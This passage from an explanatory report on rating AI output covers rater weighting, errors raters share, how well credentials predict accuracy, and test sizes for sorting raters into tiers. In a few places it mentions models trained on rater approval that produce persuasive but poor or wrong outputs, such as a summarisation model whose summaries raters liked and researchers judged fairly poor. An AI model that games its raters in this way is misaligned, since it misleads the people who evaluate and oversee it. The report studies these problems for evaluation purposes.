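| 7 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 9 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Matches with the majority | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | |
| Matches after reweighting | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | |

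A and B each match the majority on eight of the ten outputs, and the other three raters each match it on seven. This small difference is enough to change the guess about output 10 from right to wrong. Someone who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to give a right verdict as a wrong one, so the two rejections from A and B multiply the odds against the output by 4 × 4 = 16. For someone who is right 70% of the time, the ratio is 7/3, so the three approvals multiply the odds in its favour by only about 12.7.

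With that answer changed, A and B each match the current answers on nine outputs, and the others each match on six. In the next round, A and B outweigh the other three on output 10 by 81 to 3.4. No other answer changes, so the process stops, with the two good raters having outvoted the three weaker ones without an answer key.

The example gives each rater a single accuracy. The full method estimates two rates for each rater, the share *t* of right outputs that they approve and the false approval rate *f*, and it treats each answer as a probability instead of a firm guess. If *c* is the share of outputs that are right, the odds that a particular output is right are

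*c*/(1 − *c*) × (*t*/*f* for each rater who approved it) × ((1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*) for each rater who rejected it).

If a rater approves 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, their approval multiplies the odds that an output is good by nine. Approval from someone who approves everything leaves the odds unchanged. Agreement between raters lets an evaluator estimate each rater's false approval rate, which would otherwise require an answer key.

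### The gain over counting votes

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters: five experts, five mediocre raters and two who were usually wrong. With five labels per item, majority vote found the right answer 87.3% of the time and Dawid–Skene weighting 94.4%. With only three labels per item, Dawid–Skene still reached 88.2%, slightly better than majority vote with five.

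Part of this advantage came from the two bad raters. The method can use a rater who is nearly always wrong by counting that person's approval as evidence against the output. When the researchers replaced the two with mediocre raters, the advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. It rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points over majority vote when raters' errors depended on the true answer. This case is probably the closest to rating AI output, where a lenient rater may approve nearly every right answer and half of the wrong ones.

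*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method, MACE, to real AI output. The researchers paid 420 crowd workers to compare answers that people and GPT-4o had written from search results. Five workers judged each pair, at about six US cents per judgment, and MACE estimated each worker's competence and weighted the votes. The researchers point out that MACE can't protect against a task that most workers are unable to do. They compared a sample of the results with expert judgments and found no sign of such a failure. But they had left out factual correctness, because checking an answer against its sources takes detailed study, and a shared failure seems most likely there.

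The approach can also work for written answers. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* describes a framework that scores workers by comparing their short answers with those of others, but only for factual questions with a single correct answer. This restriction makes sense because good answers to an open question need not be similar.

Another extension of the Dawid–Skene model, from *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024), accounts for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easily people can guess the answer.

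### When raters share an error

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters make mistakes independently for a given true answer, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls its key assumption. If one rater wrongly approves an output, another should be no more likely to approve it. A persuasive wrong answer breaks this assumption, because whatever fooled one rater is likely to fool others.

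Suppose the same five raters judge ten new outputs. Six are easy, and everyone judges them correctly. The other four are wrong but cite convincing sources that don't exist. A and B look up the sources, but C, D and E don't.

| Outputs | A and B | C, D and E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, easy | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 wrong, easy | reject | reject | reject |
| 4 wrong, persuasive | reject | approve | approve |

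C, D and E match the majority on all ten outputs, and A and B match on six. Reweighting the votes gives C, D and E even more influence, so the answers never change. The method estimates their false approval rate at zero, although they approved four of the seven wrong outputs (57%). It also estimates that A and B rejected four of the seven outputs it counts as right, although they made no mistakes. An evaluator who used these estimates to assign tiers would put C, D and E in the expert tier and A and B at the bottom.

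In the earlier example, three of the five raters, C, D and E, were also wrong together on output 10. The method still reached the right answer because they had made separate mistakes on other outputs, which lowered their weights. A single persuasive answer may do little harm. Harm is more likely when the same raters repeatedly fall for the same kind of answer, as they might with outputs from a model trained on raters' approval.

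Collecting more verdicts can make matters worse when raters share a bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of a rater who prefers the longer of two answers although it is worse. A second and a third rater with the same bias then confirm the choice. Suppose that right choices and attractive wrong ones each have a 90% chance of confirmation, but the evaluator assumes that wrong ones have only a 30% chance. The evaluator will triple the estimated odds that the choice is right after each confirmation, although the confirmations provide no evidence. After five confirmations, the estimated odds will have risen 243-fold. Yang and colleagues prove that methods that assume independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label in this way.

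Something similar seems to have happened in an early attempt to train a model to summarise text. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the raters liked summaries copied from the source text and often disagreed with the researchers. The model wrote summaries that the raters thought were good but the researchers thought were fairly poor. Zhang and colleagues' screened workers also agreed well with one another, though their scores had little relation to the experts'.

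### How much several opinions are worth

The clearest measurements of shared error come from language models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated how strongly their errors were correlated. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

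*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%, and gained at most 0.8 points on three other datasets. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure, so a model like Han and colleagues' would probably not have closed the gap.

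People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human raters were equivalent to four to six independent ones on the same kinds of question. The comparison somewhat favors people because the answer key was the majority view of the same pool of raters, so an error most of them shared would count as correct.

Researchers have begun to account for the overlap in their models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines how the amount and pattern of dependence between AI judges affect the strength of a consensus. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates the links between judges to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Evaluators can use such methods to detect a weak consensus. In the example with invented sources, the raters split into the same two groups four times, which would be unlikely if their mistakes were independent.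 But the votes alone can't show which group was right.

Settling that takes a different kind of evidence. Yang and colleagues' system considers both the possibility that a label is right and the possibility that it is wrong but appeals to everyone who checks it. Instead of requesting another check, it can then request a fresh label or a final ruling. In simulations where repeated checks were unreliable, tracking how the two explanations were linked reduced expected losses by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. More simply, an evaluator with a few hours could look up the sources for two or three outputs on which raters repeatedly disagree in the same way.

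### Agreement with researchers

An evaluator can compare raters with people whose judgment it trusts, rather than with one another. This protects against errors common among raters, if the trusted people don't make them too.

OpenAI used this approach in its 2020 summarisation project, where it tried to avoid the earlier mismatch by training raters closely and monitoring their agreement with researchers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that raters and researchers preferred the same summary in about 73% of comparisons in the training data. On the comparisons that researchers labelled most often, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

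Taking the majority verdict of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, the figure would have been about 81%, the chance that at least two of three would agree with them (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The actual gain was a little over half the gain expected from independence. Shared tastes may explain the shortfall, as may pairs too close for even the researchers to settle. OpenAI usually collected only one verdict per comparison because it preferred to cover more comparisons.

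Excluding the raters who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and keeping unsure verdicts worked better than discarding them. This is some evidence against strict tiers for training data, since a reward model can average out random mistakes over some 65,000 comparisons. But OpenAI had already dismissed its lowest-performing raters, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could do the job. An evaluator who needs a reliable verdict on a single output can't average out mistakes this way.

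### When the experts disagree

Agreement with experts is harder to interpret when the experts disagree among themselves. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts and a crowd to rate 200 conversations in which one person supported another. Both groups rated 21 components of empathy, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or encouraged the other person to say more. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

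The experts' median kappa with one another was 0.58, but it ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across the components. They agreed much more on things they could point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77), than on whether a reply communicated an understanding of someone's feelings (0.29). A rater with a kappa of 0.3 against the experts would thus be about as good as another expert at judging whether a reply communicated understanding, but far worse at judging practical advice. A single cutoff for agreement would treat the two results alike.

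The crowd's median kappa with the experts was 0.33, and the crowd gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. This looks like shared leniency, although three of the components describe faults, such as dismissing someone's emotions, and a high rating on those is harsh. If the crowd workers had outnumbered the experts in a Dawid–Skene analysis, the method could have rated the experts as less skilled because their standard was stricter.

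Expert agreement can even be negative. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a package of research instructions helped AI models plan and analyse a study that would use gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Two experts scored 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which system had produced them. Their intraclass correlation was −0.15. This statistic is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores for the same output are no more alike than their scores for different outputs. It can fall below 0 in a small sample whose outputs are all of similar quality.

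The two experts' scores were close in absolute terms, differing by 0.67 points on average. But outputs made with the instructions scored only 0.39 points higher than the others, which is less than the gap between the experts. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the scores therefore could not show whether the package helped. The non-expert reviewers had a slightly higher correlation of 0.11, though it was calculated somewhat differently. This does not mean they were more skilled, because agreement has very little to do with skill when the outputs are this similar.

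Experts also disagree with themselves. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. All three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. If the result holds more widely, though, even a perfect copy of an expert's first scores would often differ from the second set.

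Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then tried to make a small language model imitate each expert's scoring. Adding the written criteria to facts about the expert's background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. The researchers suggest that much of what experts do is hard to put into words, or that the experts rationalised their scores afterwards. A larger model might have used the criteria better. But if experts can't fully state their standard, raters can't learn it from written guidelines, and low agreement with an expert may partly reflect what the guidelines left out.

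### Disagreement as error and as information

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true answer, so whenever two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. By contrast, Lin and colleagues argue that experts judging business proposals can apply different but reasonable standards, and that an evaluator should represent this variety instead of removing it.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and themselves as coders. The texts that divided the three researchers also tended to divide the models and the crowd. This suggests that the cause of the disagreement lay in the texts or the instructions rather than in one type of rater. It does not prove that those texts had no right answer, because a hard question with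 a definite answer can also divide everyone. A more telling result is that agreement rose, both among people and between people and models, when the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions. At least some of the disagreement had therefore been about what the question meant.

When an output has a definite answer, such as a drug dose, a proof or a quotation, disagreement between raters means that somebody is wrong. It also helps an evaluator see which outputs to check. A lone dissenter may be the only rater who noticed the error, so the evaluator should find out what they saw before lowering their score.

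The evaluator should clarify vague instructions before judging the raters. Two people asked whether an answer is "complete" may disagree because one has a beginner in mind and the other a specialist. Neither is wrong, and tiers based on their judgments would mostly reflect which interpretation was more common.

For matters of taste or values, such as which joke is funnier or how blunt a piece of advice should be, disagreement can be what the evaluator wants to find. Weighting raters by agreement would treat people with minority tastes as unskilled and further reduce their influence. An evaluator can still check for carelessness by repeating a few items some weeks later, since people with unusual but settled tastes will usually give similar answers, unlike those who click at random. The check should allow for small changes, because Lin and colleagues' experts often changed their ratings by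 a point.

Many AI outputs raise several issues at once. A medical answer may contain a wrong dose, leave out something that only some patients need, and adopt a tone that some readers find cold. A single overall score combines all three, so the evaluator cannot tell whether a rater who disagrees missed the wrong dose or disliked the tone. If the evaluator asks about each issue separately, they can count agreement on the dose towards a rater's tier and ignore opinions about the tone.

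## Whether credentials predict accurate judgment

An evaluator who sorts raters by credential assumes that people with better credentials judge more accurately. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking scientists and clinicians questions from their own fields and comparing their answers with the facts. The results suggest that some credentials help distinguish specialists from other people, but credentials are much less useful for ranking specialists against each other.

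### Esteem and accuracy in six workshops

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, studied 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants first described their training, experience and current role, in some workshops for only about a minute each. They then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on test questions about the workshop's topic. The average rating each person received from the others measured their peer esteem.

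Participants in the six workshops largely agreed on who the experts were, even where most of them had not met. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85 overall. Peer ratings rose with years of experience in every workshop, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. Their correlations with publications and with qualifications were each significant in only two workshops.

The participants next answered 5 to 10 factual questions, for which the researchers had the answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. They answered once alone and again after seeing one another's estimates, usually with a discussion in between. The researchers scored how far each person's best guesses were from the truth and correlated this error with esteem:

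| Workshop | People | Questions | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| public health | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

Because the score measures error, a negative correlation means that more esteemed people were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that qualifications, publication records and experience are often poor guides to performance, and that the only way to identify accurate people is to test them.

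Nine of the twelve correlations in the table are negative, which favors the esteemed experts more than this conclusion suggests. Combining the workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, gives a correlation of about −0.19 for the first answers and −0.18 for the second, both just short of significance. No single workshop was big enough to detect a modest effect. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 in either direction to be significant, and the one for the risk analysts' second answers fell short by a few thousandths. Five to ten questions also measure accuracy poorly, which makes any true correlation look weaker.

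There may well be a real link between esteem and accuracy, but it is probably modest. Even a true correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9% of the variation in accuracy between people, so reputation would still be a weak predictor of how well a person judges.

Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average answer was usually about as good as the most esteemed person's, or better. This comparison favours the group because it uses the group's answers from after the discussion and the esteemed person's from before it.

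### Range restriction

The workshops reveal little about how specialists compare with laypeople, because nearly everyone there was a professional. In two of them, all the participants had relevant postgraduate qualifications. Their qualifications had almost no correlation with how highly their peers rated them, because the qualifications varied so little. Due to this problem, which statisticians call range restriction, the weak correlation doesn't show whether credentials matter in more varied groups.

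The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *R* be the correlation between a credential and accuracy in the whole population. Let *u* be the spread (standard deviation) of the credential in the sample, divided by its spread in the population. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the credential, and people scatter evenly around that line, the correlation in the sample is

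*Ru* / √(1 − *R*² + *R*²*u*²).

Suppose the correlation between training and accurate judgment is 0.5 across the population, but training varies only 40% as much among the people at a workshop. The correlation at the workshop will then be about 0.22, and researchers would be unlikely to detect it in a group of 20.

Range restriction is a good reason to doubt that the workshops show degrees to be useless, but a weaker reason to doubt that they show the same about long experience. In each of the six workshops, the least experienced participant had at most a year of relevant experience and the most experienced had at least 37 years. In five of the workshops, esteem was more closely related to experience than to degrees. If decades of practice made people much more accurate, the esteemed participants should have been more clearly ahead of the others in accuracy.

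### Reef scientists and psychologists

A later study had more people and more questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to estimate future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. For each question, participants gave a best guess and a range, which the researchers adjusted so that it should contain the truth 80% of the time. The researchers could later score 13 of the questions.

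People with the title of doctor or professor did no better than people without it. Age, type of employer and previous work as an adviser on the reef made no clear difference either. Years of experience in a topic, such as water quality or coral ecology, did not predict accuracy on questions about it, and neither did people's ratings of their own knowledge.

The 54 people who had written at least one scientific paper or technical report gave better ranges than the 22 who had written none; their ranges typically contained the truth on two more of the 13 questions. But the number of publications did not matter among all participants, and published participants' best guesses were not clearly more accurate. Perhaps doing some research teaches people how uncertain estimates are, and doing more adds little. The difference could also be chance, since Hemming and colleagues compared people on many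 characteristics.

Participants also nominated people they considered experts, and novices they thought might have some insight. Thirteen of the nominated experts and six of the nominated novices took part, and the two groups' scores overlapped considerably. The novices may have been slightly less accurate, but six people are too few to tell. Some of the best performers had not been nominated. The expert nominations went to 85 men and 37 women, although the women in the study were more accurate on average. Women's ranges contained the truth 81% of the time, close to the 80% target, while men's ranges were narrower and contained it 61% of the time. Hemming and colleagues had no data on the proportion of men in the field, so they could not tell whether the nominations were biased.

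Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, studied a task closer to rating AI output, because a published finding, like an AI's answer, can look convincing and still be wrong. They asked 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career psychologists, to read 25 published claims from social and behavioural science and estimate the chance that each result would appear again when other researchers repeated the study. For 21 of the 25 claims, the group's average estimate was above 50% if the result did appear again or below 50% if it did not.

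Most background characteristics, including education and number of publications, did not clearly predict who was accurate. Accuracy did correlate with the number of courses people had taken in statistics or research methods (0.40) and with their score on a short numeracy test (0.42). People with experience of pre-registration, which means publicly recording a study's plan in advance, were also more accurate. The researchers tested many characteristics on only 25 people, so some of these results may be due to chance. They would also have missed any correlation much below 0.4 in a group that small, so a doctorate could still have a modest effect.

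Still, it makes sense that statistics courses would be a better guide than degree level. Someone judging whether a finding will hold up needs to notice a small sample or an implausibly large effect, and a doctorate in psychology doesn't guarantee that skill. Range restriction also affected the test of open-minded thinking that Wintle and colleagues gave participants. Everyone scored highly, so the test could not separate good judges from bad ones.

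### Cancer researchers and failed replications

Experts did badly on a similar task in cancer research. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast the results of repeating six well-known experiments on mice. They forecast whether each repeat would find a statistically significant effect and whether the effect would be as large as the original. Five of the repeats had results by publication, and none had found a significant effect or one as large as the original.

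The researchers scored forecasts with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, on which answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In forecasts of significance for the three experiments that both groups assessed, the experts averaged 0.43 and the trainees 0.51, so the experts did better than the trainees but much worse than if they had answered 50% every time. In forecasts of effect size, the two groups had the same average, and the typical trainee did slightly better than the typical expert.

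Experts did slightly worse on experiments in their own area, scoring 0.61 for significance compared with 0.52 on other experiments, though the difference could be due to chance. They were also more optimistic about their own area, where 63% of their forecasts gave a success at least a 75% chance, compared with 51% elsewhere. Perhaps people who work on a topic are more inclined to believe its published results.

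Experts with a higher h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each) were somewhat more accurate at forecasting whether experiments would replicate. This is one of the few signs that a measure of standing can rank specialists by accuracy. However, every replication failed, so lower forecasts automatically scored better, and someone who answered 0% to every question without reading the papers would have scored perfectly. The researchers with a high h-index gave lower forecasts, but the study can't show whether they could tell a sound experiment from an unsound one. Similarly, a rater who rejects every AI answer would score perfectly on a test containing only wrong answers.

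### A qualification that did predict accuracy

The clearest evidence that credentials predict accurate judgment comes from wound care. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) showed 481 health professionals in Germany 30 photographs of leg ulcers and asked them whether each wound had maceration, the swelling and softening of skin after long contact with fluid. Of these professionals, 249 were nurses with a certificate in wound care or doctors who specialised or were training in dermatology. The other 232 were nurses and doctors without such training.

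| Group | Accuracy | Macerated wounds missed |
|---|---|---|
| specialised qualification | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| no specialised qualification | 73.2% | 29.5% |

If "no maceration" counts as approval, the last column is the false approval rate, and it was much lower in the qualified group. The qualification still made a difference of about 8 percentage points in accuracy after the researchers adjusted for experience, confidence, age and other characteristics. Having worked in a job focused on wound care made no difference.

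Years of work did not significantly predict accuracy in the same analysis, but experience may still help. Before adjusting for other differences, clinicians with up to five years of work were right 73.1% of the time, and those with more were right 80.4% of the time. People may learn a lot in their first few years and little afterwards, which an analysis that assumes the same gain from every year could miss. A rule that requires a few years of practice could therefore make sense even if 20 years are no better than ten.

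The answer key is a weakness of the study. A certified wound expert chose 110 photographs that seemed clear, and five more people with the same organisation's wound-care qualification judged them. The researchers then picked the study's 30 photographs from those on which all five agreed. Certified participants may have scored well partly because they had learned the same conventions, though this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the photographs showed clear-cut cases. A better test would use wounds whose condition had been established by other means, but Kücking and colleagues note that maceration is hard to verify objectively.

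The groups' scores also overlapped. The study's figures imply that a randomly chosen qualified clinician would outscore a randomly chosen unqualified one roughly three times in four. Together, all the characteristics in the analysis explained 24% of the variation in accuracy. Confidence helped predict accuracy, although among the cancer researchers the more confident forecasters did worse.

The participants without wound-care training were practising nurses and doctors, so sorting by medical or nursing licence alone would have put both groups in the same tier. An evaluator who needs people to check wound-care advice should ask for the specialised certificate.

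### When experience turns into skill

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, offered a reason why experience helps in some fields but not in others. Research on decision-making had found that experts make serious errors, while research on thinking had found them better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau argued that both findings were right but incomplete, because competence depends on the task as well as the person. Experts tend to do well when they judge stable things rather than human behaviour, see similar cases repeatedly and find out whether they were right, and they tend to do badly when these conditions are missing.

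Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that experience produces skill only when feedback is quick and accurate and the task is predictable. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since tomorrow's weather shows whether today's forecast was right. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that forecasts of temperature and rain or snow were highly accurate, with much greater differences between the two tasks than between forecasters. By contrast, *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes* reports that experts were no better than laypeople at explaining anecdotes about clever animals. Nobody can check what the animal was thinking, so experts never learn which of their explanations were wrong.

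Predictability also limits how far apart two tiers can be. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, use an equation for the correlation between a person's judgments and the true outcomes. Leaving out a small term, it is

accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ,

where *G* is how well the person's way of weighing the evidence matches the way it really bears on the outcome, *R*ₑ is how predictable the outcome is from that evidence, and *R*ₛ is how consistently the person judges. Suppose a specialist has 0.9 for both *G* and *R*ₛ, and a novice has 0.6 and 0.7. On a task with a predictability of 0.9, the specialist's accuracy is 0.73 and the novice's 0.38. If predictability falls to 0.3, the figures are 0.24 and 0.13. The specialist knows just as much as before, but the gap has shrunk by two-thirds and is much harder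 to detect.

In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, accuracy varied widely between professions. Bank loan officers' judgments of whether firms would fail or repay a loan had correlations of between 0.51 and 0.58 with the outcomes. For professional security analysts' predictions of investment returns, the correlation was only 0.12. It was also 0.12 when 15 psychologists and 15 psychiatrists read the files of 40 patients and predicted who would be violent in their first week in hospital. In another study with the same kind of files, the correlation for 14 students was 0.24. With so few patients, this doesn't show that students are better, but there is no sign that the professional qualification helped.

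In political forecasting, which is similarly difficult, accuracy differed more clearly between experts and non-experts than among experts. *Expert Political Judgment* summarises Philip Tetlock's study of forecasters who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. They were barely more accurate than a rule that gave each of three outcomes an equal chance. They beat undergraduates, but forecasters with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

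The evidence from teaching is more favourable to experience. *Where experience makes a difference* reports that experienced teachers judged student profiles more accurately overall than novice teachers did. But the difference was not significant for any individual profile, and accuracy varied substantially within both groups. Putting every experienced teacher in the top tier would raise that tier's average accuracy but would also admit some poor judges.

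### Which tiers a credential can separate

Among raters of AI output, a credential is most useful for separating novices from people with specialist knowledge. It should certify the knowledge that the items require, as the wound-care certificate did. MultiPref's rule, a graduate degree "in the relevant field", is reasonable if the field is narrow enough. Requiring a short period of practice may also help keep out beginners.

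Credentials are much weaker at separating intermediate from expert raters. Among specialists, titles, reputation and long experience have at best a modest link with accuracy, and the evidence on publications is mixed. GDPval's professionals averaged 14 years in their occupations, but these studies give little reason to expect them to judge better than colleagues with seven years.

Experience deserves more weight in occupations where people learn quickly whether they were right. A programmer who runs code every day is corrected constantly, while a strategy consultant may never find out whether a client's plan failed because of the advice. Even the programmer's feedback is mostly about code that people wrote. Practice at judging AI output is separate, and it teaches people little unless someone tells them which of their verdicts were wrong.

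An evaluator hiring for wound-care questions could therefore admit raters who hold the certificate to the intermediate tier, whether they had been nursing for five years or thirty. The evaluator could then promote them to the expert tier based on how many wrong answers they caught.

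## How many items it takes to place a rater

Promoting raters for catching wrong answers works only if they have judged enough wrong answers. When raters have judged only a handful of items, many placements result from luck, whether the items come from a qualification test, a hidden calibration set or a track record. The square-root rule for calibration items doesn't establish how many are enough.

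### Weak raters who pass and good raters who fail

Suppose a test has 20 items and a cut score of 16. A rater whose true accuracy is 70% will get 14 right on average, but will reach 16 about 24% of the time. A rater whose true accuracy is 85% will average 17, but will fall short of 16 about 17% of the time. These figures come from the binomial formula, which gives the chance of exactly *s* right answers out of *n* for someone with accuracy *p*:

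*n*! / (*s*! (*n* − *s*)!) × *p*ˢ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

Adding up the results for 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 gives the chance of passing.

How the test affects a tier depends on the base rate, the share of good raters among the candidates. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are at 85% and the rest are at 70%, 83 of the better raters pass, along with 214 of the others. The better raters therefore make up only 28% of the new expert tier. The table compares this test with some alternatives for the same candidates.

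| Cut score | 70% raters who pass | 85% raters who fail | Better raters among those who pass | Difference in average accuracy between those who pass and those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 24% | 17% | 28% | 3.8 points |
| 18 of 20 | 4% | 60% | 56% | 7.4 points |
| 40 of 50 | 8% | 12% | 55% | 8.1 points |
| 80 of 100 | 2% | 7% | 86% | 12.8 points |

The last column is relevant to comparing false approvals between tiers. The two kinds of rater differ by 15 points, but the 20-item test puts so many of them in the wrong tier that the tiers differ by less than four points. An evaluator could easily conclude that expertise makes little difference on these items, when in fact the test did not separate the experts from the other raters.

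Raising the cut to 18 fills the expert tier about as well as a 50-item test does, but it excludes 60% of the better raters. That may be acceptable on a crowdsourcing site with thousands of applicants, but it would be wasteful with cardiologists. A better pool of candidates also helps. If half of them were at 85%, the better raters would make up 78% of those who passed the original test.

For an evaluator who wants both kinds of mistake to happen only 5% of the time, the number of items needed to separate accuracies *p*₀ and *p*₁ is roughly

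2.7 × (√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

Telling a rater with 70% accuracy from one with 85% takes about 80 items, and telling 80% from 85% takes about 620. At two minutes an item, the first test takes under three hours and the second takes more than 20. It is therefore practical to separate strong raters from weak ones, but usually not to rank the strong ones.

These calculations assume that a rater's result on one item doesn't help predict their result on the next. Ten questions about the same long answer don't count as ten items, because a rater who misunderstood the answer may get most of them wrong. In simulated tests of language models, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that ignoring such clusters makes scores look more certain than they are.

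### Scoring wrong and correct outputs separately

So far the example has treated accuracy as a single number. Let *c* again be the share of outputs that are right, *t* the share of right outputs that a rater approves, and *f* the false approval rate. The rater's accuracy is

*ct* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*).

A rater who approves everything has *t* and *f* both equal to 1, so their accuracy equals *c*. If 80% of the outputs are right, this rater always passes the 20-item test, while the careful rater, who is 85% accurate, fails about one time in six.

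Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, proposed a score that avoids the problem. They define a spammer as someone whose chance of giving a label doesn't depend on the true answer, which here means that *t* equals *f*. This covers raters who approve everything, reject everything or toss a coin. Their score is (*t* − *f*)², which is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect rater, and the share of right outputs doesn't affect it. They square the difference because a reliably wrong rater is useful once somebody reverses the verdicts. For assigning tiers it seems better to leave out the square, because it would place reliably wrong raters among the experts.

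Language models that judge other models' work are an extreme example. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the AI judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would be about 91% accurate, while one that approved everything would be 92.5% accurate.

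Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected a larger share of invalid feedback (53.5%) than any other judge and approved a smaller share of valid feedback (83.8%). Its accuracy on this mix was about 82%, well below the others. Sorting by accuracy would put it in the bottom tier, even though it was the best at telling valid feedback from invalid, with a *t* − *f* of 0.37 compared with 0.21 for the judge in the previous paragraph.

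In a talk, Ipeirotis (2011) described a human worker who labeled every item "G", whichever of four categories it belonged to. Common filters may miss such workers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for removing careless raters and found that most of the methods were far better at catching simulated raters who clicked at random than ones who always gave the same answer.

Separate scores also let an evaluator correct an approval rate. If a tier approves a share *a* of a model's outputs, rearranging the formula for approval gives the share that is right:

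*c* = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If raters approve 90% of correct outputs (*t* = 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.3), and they approve 78% of a model's outputs overall, the model is probably right 80% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two rates to show that uncorrected approval is too high for a model that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for a better one. The correction becomes very unstable as *f* approaches *t*, and it is impossible with a rater who approves everything. Jain and colleagues estimated the share of valid feedback with a method based on the same relation. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst AI judge on its own.

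### How many wrong outputs a test needs

A rater's false approval rate depends only on the wrong outputs in the test, and many tests have few of them. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for this rate.

| Wrong outputs judged | Wrongly approved | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
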